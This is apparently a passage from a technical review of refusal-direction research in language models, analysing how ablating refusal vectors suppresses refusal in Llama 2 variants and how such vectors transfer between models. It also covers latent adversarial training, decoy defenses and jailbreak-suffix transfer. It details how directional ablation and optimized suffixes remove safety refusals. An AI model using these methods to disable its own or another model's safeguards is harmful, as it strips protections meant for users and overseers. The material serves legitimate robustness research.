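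If refusal contributes 5 to the average difference and the decoy contributes 20, the decoy accounts for 94% of the squared length (400 of 425). The estimated refusal vector then has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the real one. In Llama 3 8B, the decoys cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%. An SVD of such a model could show a highly concentrated difference between harmful and harmless prompts while giving almost no information about what makes the model refuse.

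Ordinary training has no such aim, so this example establishes only that variance does not always correspond to control. Labunets found a milder case in released versions of OLMo 2 1B from successive stages of training. From supervised fine-tuning onward, the stable ranks largely overlapped across layers and the refusal vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but ablation removed much less refusal from the supervised fine-tuned version than from the later ones.

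A more direct test would be to ablate the second component alone, and then both components together. If the second component helps produce refusal, removing both should suppress refusal more than removing the first alone. Abbas and colleagues ablated only the average vector. The LAT model then refused slightly less often than the released model did after ablation of its own vector, so this result is not evidence that the second component was sustaining refusal.

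### What the adapters learned from

Abbas and colleagues do not name the data they used to train the adapters. The best clue is the code, since Casper and colleagues ran their own Llama 2 experiments on BeaverTails and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which contains pairs of chatbot replies with one marked as preferred. Neither dataset consists simply of harmful requests paired with refusals.

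If the adapters learned from either one, the perturbations targeted more than refusal. An untargeted perturbation on a harmless question makes a helpful answer less likely, and there is no particular reason to expect it to point away from the refusal direction. The training would then have made the model's good replies more robust in general, and any effect on refusal would be partly incidental.

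It is also unclear whether Abbas and colleagues repeated the first stage of those experiments, which was fine-tuning on desirable text, undesirable text and trojans. If they did, both adapted models were trained on thousands of undesirable replies that the released model was not trained on in that form, and this alone could have changed how the adapted models refuse.

The choice of dataset could also matter. When Casper and colleagues tried to remove the same trojans using each dataset, LAT worked better than embedding-space training with the Anthropic data but worse with BeaverTails.

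### Missing controls

The most important missing control is an adapter trained on the same data without perturbations. Without it, a difference between the released model and the LAT model could come from either the perturbations or the further training.

Labunets found that varying the openings of refusals changed the spectrum in OLMo 2 1B, which shows that training data can have this effect without any perturbation. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens, and compared versions that had just reached a 60% refusal rate.

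A short calculation suggests why more varied openings raise the stable rank. If we represent each refusal only by its first token, the stable rank of the set is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 when every refusal starts with "I" and 4 when four openings are equally common. Hidden states don't follow this formula exactly, but their stable rank also rose. A dataset whose replies mostly begin the same way could therefore make refusal more concentrated, whether or not the training shifts any hidden states.

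The embedding-trained model is a partial control for the training data. Abbas and colleagues trained both adapters with the same code, so they probably used the same data. If so, the data alone did not create the large second component, because the embedding-trained model doesn't have one. Comparing the two adapters is therefore more informative than comparing either one with the released model. The effect also looks larger in this comparison, since the first component is about 10 points higher after LAT than after embedding-space training.

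The two adapters may differ in more than where the perturbation enters. Abbas and colleagues adapted the training parameters for each method and do not report the limits on perturbation size. A perturbation of the same size might be large relative to an embedding but small relative to a hidden state at layer 4. In their layer sweep, Casper and colleagues dealt with this by setting the limit to a fixed proportion of the activations' length. They warn that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and that the perturbation size is hard to choose in a principled way. If the embedding perturbations were relatively weak, the comparison may reflect the strength of the perturbation more than its location.

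Abbas and colleagues also did not report the random-shift control that Casper and colleagues had used. If random shifts at layer 4 produced the same second component, the search for damaging shifts would not be the cause.

All the spectra come from layer 14. This is a reasonable choice, because Abbas and colleagues also ablated vectors from other layers and found that layer 14 remained the most effective in all three models. But a spectrum from one layer can't show whether the second component first appears at layer 4, where the LAT perturbations enter, or develops later.

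### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated this comparison of spectra on a newer model. Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in OLMo 2 1B, so the values in Llama 2 are not unusual, but the numbers are only roughly comparable because that study did not include LAT and built its matrix differently. Muhamed and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against their decoys, LAT and other trained defenses on Llama 3 8B, which does not show whether those models share the large second component.

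## Swapping refusal vectors between models, and why some transfer better

Abbas and colleagues also swapped refusal vectors between three versions of Llama 2 7B, ablating one model's vector in another. Ablating the LAT model's vector suppressed refusal in the other two models more than ablating their own vectors did. Swapping vectors helps separate how strong a vector is from how well a model resists ablation. Testing each model with only its own vector mixes the two.

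### The swap experiment

The test set had 520 harmful requests, made up of 420 AdvBench prompts not used to compute the vectors and 100 new prompts written by GPT-4. Abbas and colleagues ablated one layer-14 vector at a time, at every layer and token, and counted how many requests the model still refused. The table's diagonal shows the results for each model's own vector, and standard errors are in brackets.

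| Model tested | Released model's vector | Embedding-trained model's vector | LAT model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 20.4% (1.8) | not tested | 10.8% (1.4) |
| Embedding-space training | 24.0% (1.9) | 38.1% (2.1) | 13.7% (1.5) |
| LAT | 25.8% (1.9) | not tested | 16.9% (1.6) |

For both vectors with results for every model in the table, the LAT model refuses most often and the released model least often. Every model refuses least often when the LAT vector is used.

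The LAT model does badly when each model is tested against its own vector because its vector is the strongest of the three. It resists that vector better than the other two models do (16.9% against 10.8% and 13.7%). Abbas and colleagues instead describe a trade-off, in which LAT makes a model more resistant to other models' vectors but more vulnerable to its own.

The ranking of the models therefore depends on which vector is ablated. When each model's own vector is used, the embedding-trained model looks by far the most robust and the LAT model the least. When the strongest vector tested on each model is used, the LAT model ranks first and the released model last. Anyone measuring resistance to ablation should use the strongest vector available, even if it comes from another model.

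The LAT vector's strength doesn't seem to come from an especially good fit to the LAT model. It leaves 47% fewer refusals than the released model's vector does in the released model, 43% fewer in the embedding-trained model and 34% fewer in the LAT model. If fit explained its strength, this advantage would be largest in the LAT model, but it is smallest there.

### Which differences are larger than chance

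The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the two vectors tested on the released model, this is √(1.77² + 1.36²) = 2.23 points. Their rates differ by 9.6 points, or 4.3 standard errors. The table gives the same calculation for the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in refusal (points) | Standard errors |
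|---|---|---|
| Released model: own vector against LAT vector | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Embedding-trained model: own vector against LAT vector | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| Embedding-trained model: own vector against released vector | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| LAT model: released vector against own vector | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| LAT vector: LAT model against released model | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Released vector: LAT model against released model | 5.4 | 2.1 |
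| Own vectors: released model against LAT model | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The strength of the LAT vector is well supported. The difference in the last row is not enough to show that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own vector than supervised safety fine-tuning does, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time.

Of the same 520 prompts, the released model refused 106 and the LAT model refused 88. A paired test might show whether this difference is statistically significant. It counts only the prompts that one model refused and the other did not. The difference of 18 would be significant at the 5% level if there were at most 84 such prompts, but Abbas and colleagues report only each model's total.

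There is moderate evidence that LAT makes a model more resistant to a given vector. The LAT model refuses more often than the released model by 2.9 standard errors with one vector and 2.1 with the other. It also refuses more often than the embedding-trained model, by 3.3 points with one vector and 1.7 with the other, but both differences are within 1.5 standard errors. The experiment therefore can't show whether latent or embedding-space training gives more resistance.

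All these standard errors reflect only the choice of test prompts, and not how much the results would vary between training runs.

### The embedding-trained model's weak vector

The embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of requests after its own vector was ablated, which Abbas and colleagues describe as the most robust result of the three. But a robust model should also resist ablation with vectors from other models, and this one's refusal rate fell to 24.0% with the released model's vector and 13.7% with the LAT model's. With the released model's vector, it refused only 3.7 percentage points more often than the released model did, a difference within 1.5 standard errors. Most of its apparent robustness therefore seems to come from the poor quality of its own vector.

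Layer 14 was the most effective in all three models, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference in transfer. But Abbas and colleagues took every vector from the last token, and the best token position may have changed during training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the token position where the refusal direction is found.

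Refusal vectors from different layers of the same model can differ greatly in strength. Labunets found that in OLMo 2 1B, vectors from layers 7 to 10 suppressed refusal most, those from later layers were progressively weaker, and those from early layers had almost no effect.

The spectrum also suggests that the embedding-trained model's vector should be the weakest. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behavior, worked better when the individual differences used to compute them pointed in similar directions. The first component's share of the variance roughly reflects this agreement, and the embedding-trained model has the smallest share of the three Llama 2 models.

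*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this agreement measure depends on how the researcher pairs the prompts, even though the pairing doesn't affect the vector. The harmful and harmless prompts in the Llama 2 study had no natural pairing, so some of the disagreement among the pairwise differences has no bearing on the vector's quality.

### What the experiment left out

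Nobody tested the embedding-trained model's vector on the other two models. Abbas and colleagues write that LAT improves robustness to vectors from both of the other training methods, but they tested it against a vector from only one. Testing the embedding-trained model's vector on the other two models would also show whether it is weak in all three models or only in the one it came from.

They also do not report refusal rates without ablation. If the adapters changed how often the models refuse in normal use, the rates after ablation would partly reflect that change. They did not test harmless requests under ablation either, so the LAT model's extra refusals could partly come from a general tendency to refuse.

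Another missing control is a random vector. Ablating one should do almost nothing, since in 4,096 dimensions it removes on average 1/4,096 of the squared length along any other direction, but the measured effect varies. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports that random directions lowered refusal by between about 1 and 3 points in four pairs of models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found a much larger effect in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where ablating a random direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 32.3%, compared with 54.7% for a borrowed refusal direction.

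To test why one refusal vector works better than another in Llama 2, a better control than a random vector would be a vector unrelated to refusal that removes as much from the hidden states as the LAT vector does. Comparing against a random vector probably wouldn't explain the difference.

### Why vectors work in related models at all

A vector is a list of numbers, and the same list can represent different things in two models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two networks that compute the same function but whose internal spaces are rotated relative to each other. An attacker finds the most damaging shift to the first network's hidden states and applies it to the second. The shift does cos θ times as much damage to the second network as to the first, where θ is the angle between the directions from which the two networks read their outputs.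 For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, cos θ averages about 0.012 in absolute value, so the attack almost never transfers.

Fine-tuning a model mostly preserves the coordinate system of its hidden states. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved 13 versions. Given the same text, any two versions produced hidden states with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks that used learned input embeddings transferred consistently between the fine-tuned versions but almost never between independent models.

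The three Llama 2 models differ only in their adapters, so they probably share coordinates too. They may even have inherited the refusal direction from before safety training. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and found that the corresponding base models expressed them much as the chat models did, on both harmful and harmless instructions, which they suggest is because safety training uses an existing direction instead of creating one.

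A refusal vector taken from another model can also strengthen refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* tests this on a Llama 2 7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Steering the model with its parent's refusal direction, at the layer that yielded the fine-tuned model's own direction, cut the success rate of optimized-suffix attacks from 31% to 4%.

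Shared coordinates explain why a borrowed vector works in a related model, but not why it should work better than the model's own.

### How a borrowed vector could be better

The simplest explanation is that the LAT vector points more accurately along a refusal direction that all three models share. Suppose refusal depends on the component along a unit direction u, and we ablate a unit vector v that has cosine c with u. A refusal signal of size a along u extends ca along v. Ablation subtracts ca times v, which reduces the component along u by c²a. The remaining refusal signal is

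a(1 − c²)

A vector with a cosine of 0.9 (an angle of 26°) leaves 19% of the signal, and one with a cosine of 0.97 (14°) leaves 6%, so a small difference in angle makes a large difference in what remains.

Refusal rates can change even faster. Suppose the signal varies evenly from 20 to 100 across harmful prompts, and the model refuses if more than 10 is left after ablation. At a cosine of 0.9, the model refuses prompts with a signal above 52.6, which is 59% of them. At 0.93, the cutoff rises to 74 and the model refuses 32%. In this made-up case, turning the vector about four degrees closer to the model's refusal direction nearly halves the refusal rate. The LAT vector also nearly halved the rate in the released model. The real rates can't be converted into cosines this way, because nobody has measured how the signal varies or where the threshold lies.

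#### Why a model's own vector might be inaccurate

One possible cause is sampling error, since each vector is an average over only 100 pairs of prompts. We can roughly estimate this error from the spectrum. In the released model, about 49% of the squared length of a typical difference lies along the first component. If that part is the average difference and the other 51% is random scatter, averaging 100 pairs reduces the scatter to about 0.5% of the original squared length. Scatter would then make up around 1% of the estimated vector's squared length, giving a cosine of 0.995 with the true average. The same calculation gives 1.3% scatter for the embedding-trained model and 0.8% for the LAT model.

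These errors are too small to explain the swap results. The researchers also found that refusal rates after ablation stopped changing much once they used about 100 examples. If the LAT vector is better because it is more accurate, it must have less systematic error, which averaging over more examples cannot remove.

The prompts are a likely source of such an error. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness, and all of these differences can enter the vector. Suppose refusal depends only on the first of two axes, and the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (3, 1), where the 1 comes from phrasing. Ablating this direction turns a pure refusal signal of (10, 0) into (1, −3). A tenth of the refusal signal remains, and the state has moved 3 units along the second axis. If LAT made the model less sensitive to phrasing, the average difference might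 become (6, 1). Ablating that direction would leave (0.27, −1.62), so less of the refusal signal would remain and the state would move less along the second axis.

Ablating a model's own refusal vector, however, removes the entire average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the layer where the vector was computed, so no borrowed vector can remove more of it there. If that difference is (3, 1), for example, ablating the direction (3, 1) removes all of it, including the part that controls refusal. The LAT vector's advantage would have to come from prompts that differ from the average, or from other layers where the refusal signal points in a slightly different direction. Measuring the cosine between each vector and the average difference at every layer would help to test this.

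### A more comprehensive feature, or more damage

Abbas and colleagues instead suggest that LAT's perturbations make the model explore a broader space during training, so it learns a more comprehensive representation of refusal. Its refusal vector would capture kinds of refusal that the other models' vectors miss.

Some evidence suggests that LAT does not explore broadly. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that targeted LAT exposes the model to only a narrow mode of behavior in each round, because it uses a single intervention. Training against several different interventions made models much more robust. But the Llama 2 adapter used untargeted LAT, which may explore differently.

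A comprehensive vector should have its largest advantage on harmful requests unlike those used to compute it. Of the 520 test prompts, 420 came from the dataset used to compute the vectors and 100 did not. Comparing the two groups would be a first check, but Abbas and colleagues don't report them separately. A stronger test would cover many kinds of refusal, using the prompt sets from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which computes a separate direction for each of several sets that call for non-compliance. Ablating the LAT vector and the released model's vector on each set would show whether the LAT vector works more broadly or is only stronger on the same requests.

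The third possibility is that ablating the LAT vector does more general damage, turning replies into gibberish, which also lowers the refusal rate. In the LAT model, ablating vectors from early layers (2 and 3) produced invalid replies every time, but there are no published figures for invalid replies at layer 14.

Random damage to replies is unlikely to explain why the released model's refusal rate fell from 20.4% to 10.8%. It would have had to ruin 47% of all replies, and the researchers would surely have noticed, since they read every reply by hand after finding keyword matching unreliable. Damage that mainly affected replies that would otherwise have been refusals is harder to rule out, because it would need to affect only about 50 of the 520 replies.

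A few measurements would separate these explanations:

- **Accuracy.** Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search could find a direction in the released model that controls refusal without relying on the average difference. If the LAT vector is more accurate, it should have a higher cosine with that direction than the released model's own vector does.
- **Better prompts.** Harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones in topic and phrasing should improve the released model's vector. If it then performs as well as the LAT vector, the original advantage came from the prompts.
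- **Damage.** The share of invalid replies, and the quality of answers to harmless requests, should be similar for both vectors if the LAT vector does no extra damage. Repeating the swap with the harmless-average correction would show whether the choice of zero as the reset value contributes.

### Borrowed vectors between different architectures

A refusal direction taken from another model can work better than the model's own, even without perturbation training. Bosco and Srinivasan moved refusal directions between transformers and state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The models' hidden states don't share coordinates, so they ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's. They then used the map to convert the refusal direction and ablated the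 result in the target model.

The table gives their attack success rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger direction. The random control is a random direction passed through the same map and then made perpendicular to the target's refusal direction.

| Source | Target | No ablation | Own direction | Borrowed direction | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
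| Mistral | Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The borrowed direction did better in three of the six cases, all of them transfers from a state-space model to a transformer. With 200 prompts per condition, the 28.5-point advantage from Falcon-Mamba to Llama is about six standard errors. The 10-point advantage in Mistral is about two, and the 4-point advantage in the last row is less than one.

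The map was fitted to the target's own hidden states, and Bosco and Srinivasan note that a flexible map could reconstruct the target's refusal direction instead of transferring one from the other model. They also tried a rigid rotation, which can turn the space but not reshape it. Ablating a Llama direction transferred to Falcon-Mamba this way gave 44.0% attack success, close to the 41.5% for Falcon-Mamba's own direction. This supports the idea that the models share a refusal direction, but not that borrowed directions are generally better.

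Another of their results fits the explanation based on accuracy. They tested how well the borrowed direction and the target's own direction detected harmful prompts, giving each the same small number of labeled examples from the target model. The borrowed direction also drew on many examples from the source model. On a type of harm absent from the examples, the borrowed direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the target's own direction caught 62.8%, with false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. The advantage disappeared on types of harm that were in the examples. At least for detection, then, a better estimate from another model can be more useful than a poor estimate from the target.

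### Robust source models in vision

Research on image classifiers offers a closer parallel to the LAT result. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) studied attacks that change an image slightly so that a classifier assigns it to a particular wrong class. The researchers created the attacks on one network, the source, and counted how often other networks made the same mistake. The sources were ResNet50 classifiers, some trained normally and others trained adversarially against image changes up to a given size.

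Attacks made with slightly robust source models transferred much better than those made with ordinary ones. Against a network called Xception, the success rate was 45.9% with an ordinary source, 77.2% with a source trained against changes of size 0.1, and 56.1% with one trained against changes of size 1. Against CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the rates for the same three sources were 0.4%, 11.2% and 26.7%, so the best level of robustness depends on the target.

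Springer and colleagues attribute this to features that slightly robust networks share with other networks. To test this, they altered images so that the source network represented them like a chosen target image, then checked whether other networks did the same. Xception's representations of the altered and target images had an average cosine similarity of 0.46 with an ordinary source, 0.59 with a source trained at size 0.1, and 0.40 with one trained at size 5. The researchers suspect that very robust networks ignore fragile features that ordinary networks still rely on.

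Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall in attack transfer by two opposing effects of adversarial training. It makes a network's loss change more smoothly, which helps attacks transfer, but it also makes the network's gradients less similar to those of other networks. The first effect outweighs the second only when training is light.

The parallel with LAT is only partial. Smoothness helps an attacker who searches with gradients, but a refusal vector is the difference between two averages and needs no gradient search, so shared features are the more relevant explanation. LAT might make refusal depend less on features specific to one model and more on features common to all three, which would also make the vector more accurate.

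The embedding-trained model doesn't fit this account, because it also went through adversarial training, yet its vector was the weakest on its own model. Its training may have used too much or too little perturbation, or perturbing embeddings may affect refusal differently. Its vector could be tested on the released model, and a good result there would support the parallel with vision.

### Counterparts in language models

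In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 nonsense jailbreak suffixes for each of four models. Suffixes transferred more often when they pushed hidden states further from the refusal direction, an effect similar to ablating that direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, which is harder to jailbreak, also worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama.

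That last result resembles the LAT pattern, but it doesn't separate the strength of the attack from the weakness of the target, because Qwen was also the most vulnerable of the four models to its own suffixes. Showing that Llama's suffixes are stronger would require comparing suffixes from both models on the same target, as the Llama 2 swap does with vectors.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model and the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. Training a source model to imitate the target's harmless answers increased both similarity and transfer.

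The evidence on similarity is somewhat mixed. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between similarity and the transfer of optimized suffixes within model families, but −0.34 across families.

Ablating the LAT vector removes more refusal from the released model than ablating the released model's own vector. Similarity can't explain this, because no model is more similar to the released model than itself, so the explanation must be the vector's strength. The closest test of the vision result would be to train several LAT models with different perturbation limits and ablate each one's vector in the same released model. If the vision result also holds for language models, vectors from lightly perturbed models should leave the least refusal, and vectors from heavily perturbed models should leave more.

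## Theories of why perturbation training concentrates refusal

Nobody has directly tested why latent adversarial training (LAT) left Llama 2 with a more concentrated representation of refusal and a stronger refusal vector. One possibility is that the perturbations found during training push hidden states against the refusal direction, and the model responds by strengthening that direction. Another is that the perturbations change how later layers use the hidden state, making those layers rely more on the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A third is that the wording of the refusals in the training data matters more than the perturbations. Each explanation has some support, but all need extra assumptions to explain why embedding-space training had the opposite effect.

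### Jailbreaks that weaken the refusal direction

If ordinary jailbreaks already work by weakening the refusal direction, a search for damaging shifts would probably find that direction too. Yu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks weaken it in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests: suffixes optimized with gradients, rewrites by another language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the successful prompts and averaged the change in hidden states from the plain request to the attacked version.

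In all three models, the average change pointed against the refusal direction, and it aligned far less with a control direction computed from randomly mixed prompts. Yu and colleagues then reran the successful attacks while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average for the plain harmful requests. This disabled nearly all of the attacks. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, barely changed: Llama 3 8B went from 7.24 to 7.07, and Gemma 7B rose slightly. This suggests that the intervention did not work by making the models refuse everything.

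The experiment shows that restoring this component is enough to bring refusal back, but not that every attack works by removing it. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes to suppress a different refusal direction, one whose ablation leaves the difference-in-means direction almost unchanged. These suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction itself. Because the optimization also rewarded compliant openings, suppressing the direction may not fully explain the suffixes' success.

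Yu and colleagues also found that some optimized suffixes still worked on a Llama 3 8B trained to refuse even with its refusal direction removed, often by getting the model to reply in Italian or slang. They computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, so it may not capture how the model handles harmful requests in other styles.

*TERM* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same mechanism. Its defense changes hidden states without using the refusal direction, but in Llama 3.1 8B it moved prompts with optimized suffixes toward that direction and harmless XSTest prompts away from it. This evidence is weaker because any defense that restores refusal might have the same effect, whatever the attack changed.

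### How close the direction comes to the worst perturbation

LAT searches for the most damaging shift within a size limit. Yu and colleagues tested how close the refusal direction comes to that worst case. They added vectors of length 1 to the residual stream at every layer and measured how much the model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. For each request, they ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging of the 100, and they concluded that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation.

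Random vectors are a very weak baseline, because in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B they barely overlap with any given direction. The best aligned of 99 random vectors has an average cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with it. If damage is proportional to the component along the worst direction, a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to that direction would usually do more damage than all 99 random vectors, but only a tenth as much as the worst shift.

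*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives a relation between linear classifiers' robustness to random noise and their robustness to adversarial shifts. For shifts of equal length in d dimensions, the worst-case shift changes a linear score about √d times as much as a typical random shift. In Llama 3 8B, this factor is 64.

Random vectors are a weak baseline, so it is surprising that only directions from the last few layers did well. The directions that work best for ablation usually come from the middle of the network. Directions from the last layers may rank highly because they affect the choice of the next word, such as "I" or "Sure", almost directly.

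The paper's formulas also leave some doubt about what the test measured. The paper defines the safety score as log p(refusal) divided by log p(harmful answer). The score is 0.1 if the two logs are −1 and −10, and 10 if they are −10 and −1, so it rises as refusal becomes less likely, although the paper treats a high score as safe. The added vector also points from harmless prompts toward harmful ones, which should strengthen refusal. These are probably notation errors, but code that followed the formulas exactly would have found the vectors that strengthen refusal most.

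Optimized directions are a better comparison. Wollschläger and colleagues subtracted their gradient-optimized directions from the hidden states at one layer, scaled to the length of the difference-in-means vector. On average, this produced more successful attacks than subtracting the difference in means, even though the directions were optimized for ablation rather than subtraction. The difference in means is therefore usually not the most damaging shift of its size. The search in LAT is even less constrained because it can choose a different shift for every prompt and token.

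### Why a limited shift could strengthen the direction

Even if LAT's search found the refusal direction, refusal wouldn't necessarily become more concentrated. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) rests on the same idea, yet Yu and colleagues expect it to make models depend less on a single direction. The predictions differ because LAT limits the size of the shift, whereas ReFAT's ablation removes the whole component along that direction.

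In the earlier example of a training step, a shift of 2 lowered a harmful prompt's component from 7 to 5, below the refusal threshold of 6. If training raises the original component to 9, the same shift lowers it only to 7, and the model refuses. A model trained under limited shifts can therefore resist them by making the existing component larger. This doesn't help against ablation, which sets the component to zero whether it started at 7 or 9, so a model trained under ablation has to find another way to refuse.

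A larger signal would raise the first component's share of the variance. In the Llama 2 comparison, this share rose from 49.4% in the released model to 54% after LAT. If the first component consists of the average difference and everything else stays the same size, the average difference would need to grow by only about 10% to produce this change. But that growth would not explain why the second component's share rose from about 5% to 20%.

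Another result from the same study counts against it. Abbas and colleagues plotted hidden states at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 along the two main axes of variation, and harmful and harmless prompts appeared less separate after LAT. A stronger refusal signal should have made them more separate, at least in the later layers. The plots don't include layer 14, where the researchers measured the spectrum, and two axes may miss separation in other directions.

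In training the LAT adapter for Llama 2, the search perturbed layer 4, ten layers before the one Abbas and colleagues used for their refusal vector. The search could therefore weaken that vector only indirectly, by shifting activations in a way that later layers turn into a loss of refusal. Casper and colleagues chose to perturb hidden states because these contain the abstract concepts a network uses for prediction, but the concept of refusal may barely have formed by layer 4.

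### A toy model of the readout

Perturbation training could also make ablation more effective by changing the layers that read the refusal signal. A toy model illustrates this, although it is much simpler than a language model.

In a simplified setting, the hidden states at one layer are fixed and a single vector w replaces everything after it. The model refuses a prompt with hidden state x when w·x is positive. The origin is halfway between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, so the averages are μ and −μ, and the difference in means is 2μ. Both groups are normally distributed around their averages with the same covariance Σ, which describes how far prompts scatter in each direction. The label y is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, so the margin y(w·x) is positive when the model responds correctly.

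An attacker who can shift x by a distance of at most e does the most damage by moving it directly against y times w, which lowers the margin by e‖w‖. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the same formula for other ways of measuring distance. The logistic loss under the worst shift is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + e‖w‖))

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that for linear classifiers, a closely related training objective amounts to adding a penalty on the size of w. Here the penalty matters because it changes which direction is best. If we set the derivative of the average loss to zero, the best w points along

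(Σ + cI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and c grows from zero without limit as e rises from zero to ‖μ‖, half the distance between the two averages. With no attacker, c is zero and the best w is Σ⁻¹μ, which favors directions where the prompts scatter little. As e approaches ‖μ‖, c becomes so large that Σ hardly matters and w turns toward μ. Once e reaches ‖μ‖, an attacker can make the two groups indistinguishable on average, and no readout does better than guessing.

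Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate an equivalent formula for the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) finds a similar effect in a different version of the problem, where the classifier estimates the averages and the covariance. Adversarial training leaves the estimated averages unchanged but blends the covariance with the identity matrix.

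For example, let μ be (3, 1), and let the prompts have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The averages differ more along the first axis, but the prompts also scatter more along it, so an ordinary classifier relies mainly on the second. The table shows how the best readout changes as the attacker's limit approaches ‖μ‖, which is 3.16.

| Largest shift e | Angle between w and the difference in means | Squared length of w left after ablation | Errors without an attack |
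|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53° | 64% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 28° | 22% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 9° | 2.6% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 1° | Less than 0.1% | 13.4% |

Ablating a direction from x has the same effect on w·x as deleting that direction from the readout w. Without adversarial training, ablating the difference in means leaves 64% of the readout's squared length. At e = 3 it leaves almost none, so the readout has no usable signal. The more robust readout also makes more errors on ordinary prompts, because it discards information from the second axis.

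In the toy model, ablation makes the averages for harmful and harmless prompts identical in every row of the table. Anything that w still reads is scatter, which is the same for both kinds of prompt, so any remaining refusals would be equally common for both. If the toy model is right, some of the refusals that Abbas and colleagues counted after ablation would have had nothing to do with whether the prompt was harmful.

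### Where the toy model falls short

Training doesn't change the hidden states in the toy model, so every version has the same spectrum and refusal vector. The toy model could explain why ablating a model's own vector works better after LAT, but not why LAT changed the spectrum or why the LAT model's vector also worked better in the other Llama 2 models. Explaining those results requires a theory of how training changes the layers before the readout.

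A real network can also reduce the penalty without changing the direction of its readout. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that in logistic regression, the penalty is inside the loss and fades once the margin is large. Training may therefore do little to change the readout of a chat model that already refuses confidently. It could also scale up the model's hidden states until a shift of fixed length has almost no effect.

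The way training limits the shifts also matters. Dan and colleagues compare two problems in which an attacker can change each of d coordinates by up to 6/√d. The averages differ slightly in every coordinate in the first problem, and by a large amount in a single coordinate in the second. The two are equally easy without an attack. Under attack, when d is large, the first becomes impossible while the second remains almost perfectly solvable. The embedding-space method of Xhonneux and colleagues takes steps of equal size in every coordinate, so it might favor signals that use few coordinates. Abbas and colleagues limited the overall length of the shift for both of their adapters, which does not favor such signals.

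The results of embedding-space training are the hardest for the toy model to explain. The latent and embedding-space objectives differ only in where the shift enters the network, so under the toy model both should turn the readout toward the difference in means. But the embedding-trained Llama 2 had a less concentrated spectrum than the released model and refused more often after its own refusal vector was ablated.

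One way to fix the toy model is to include the layers between the embeddings and the readout. Suppose those layers act as a matrix A, so that a shift δ in the embeddings becomes Aδ at the readout. The penalty is then e‖Aᵀw‖, and for large shifts the best readout points along (AAᵀ)⁻¹μ instead of μ, so it relies less on directions that changes to the embeddings can easily move.

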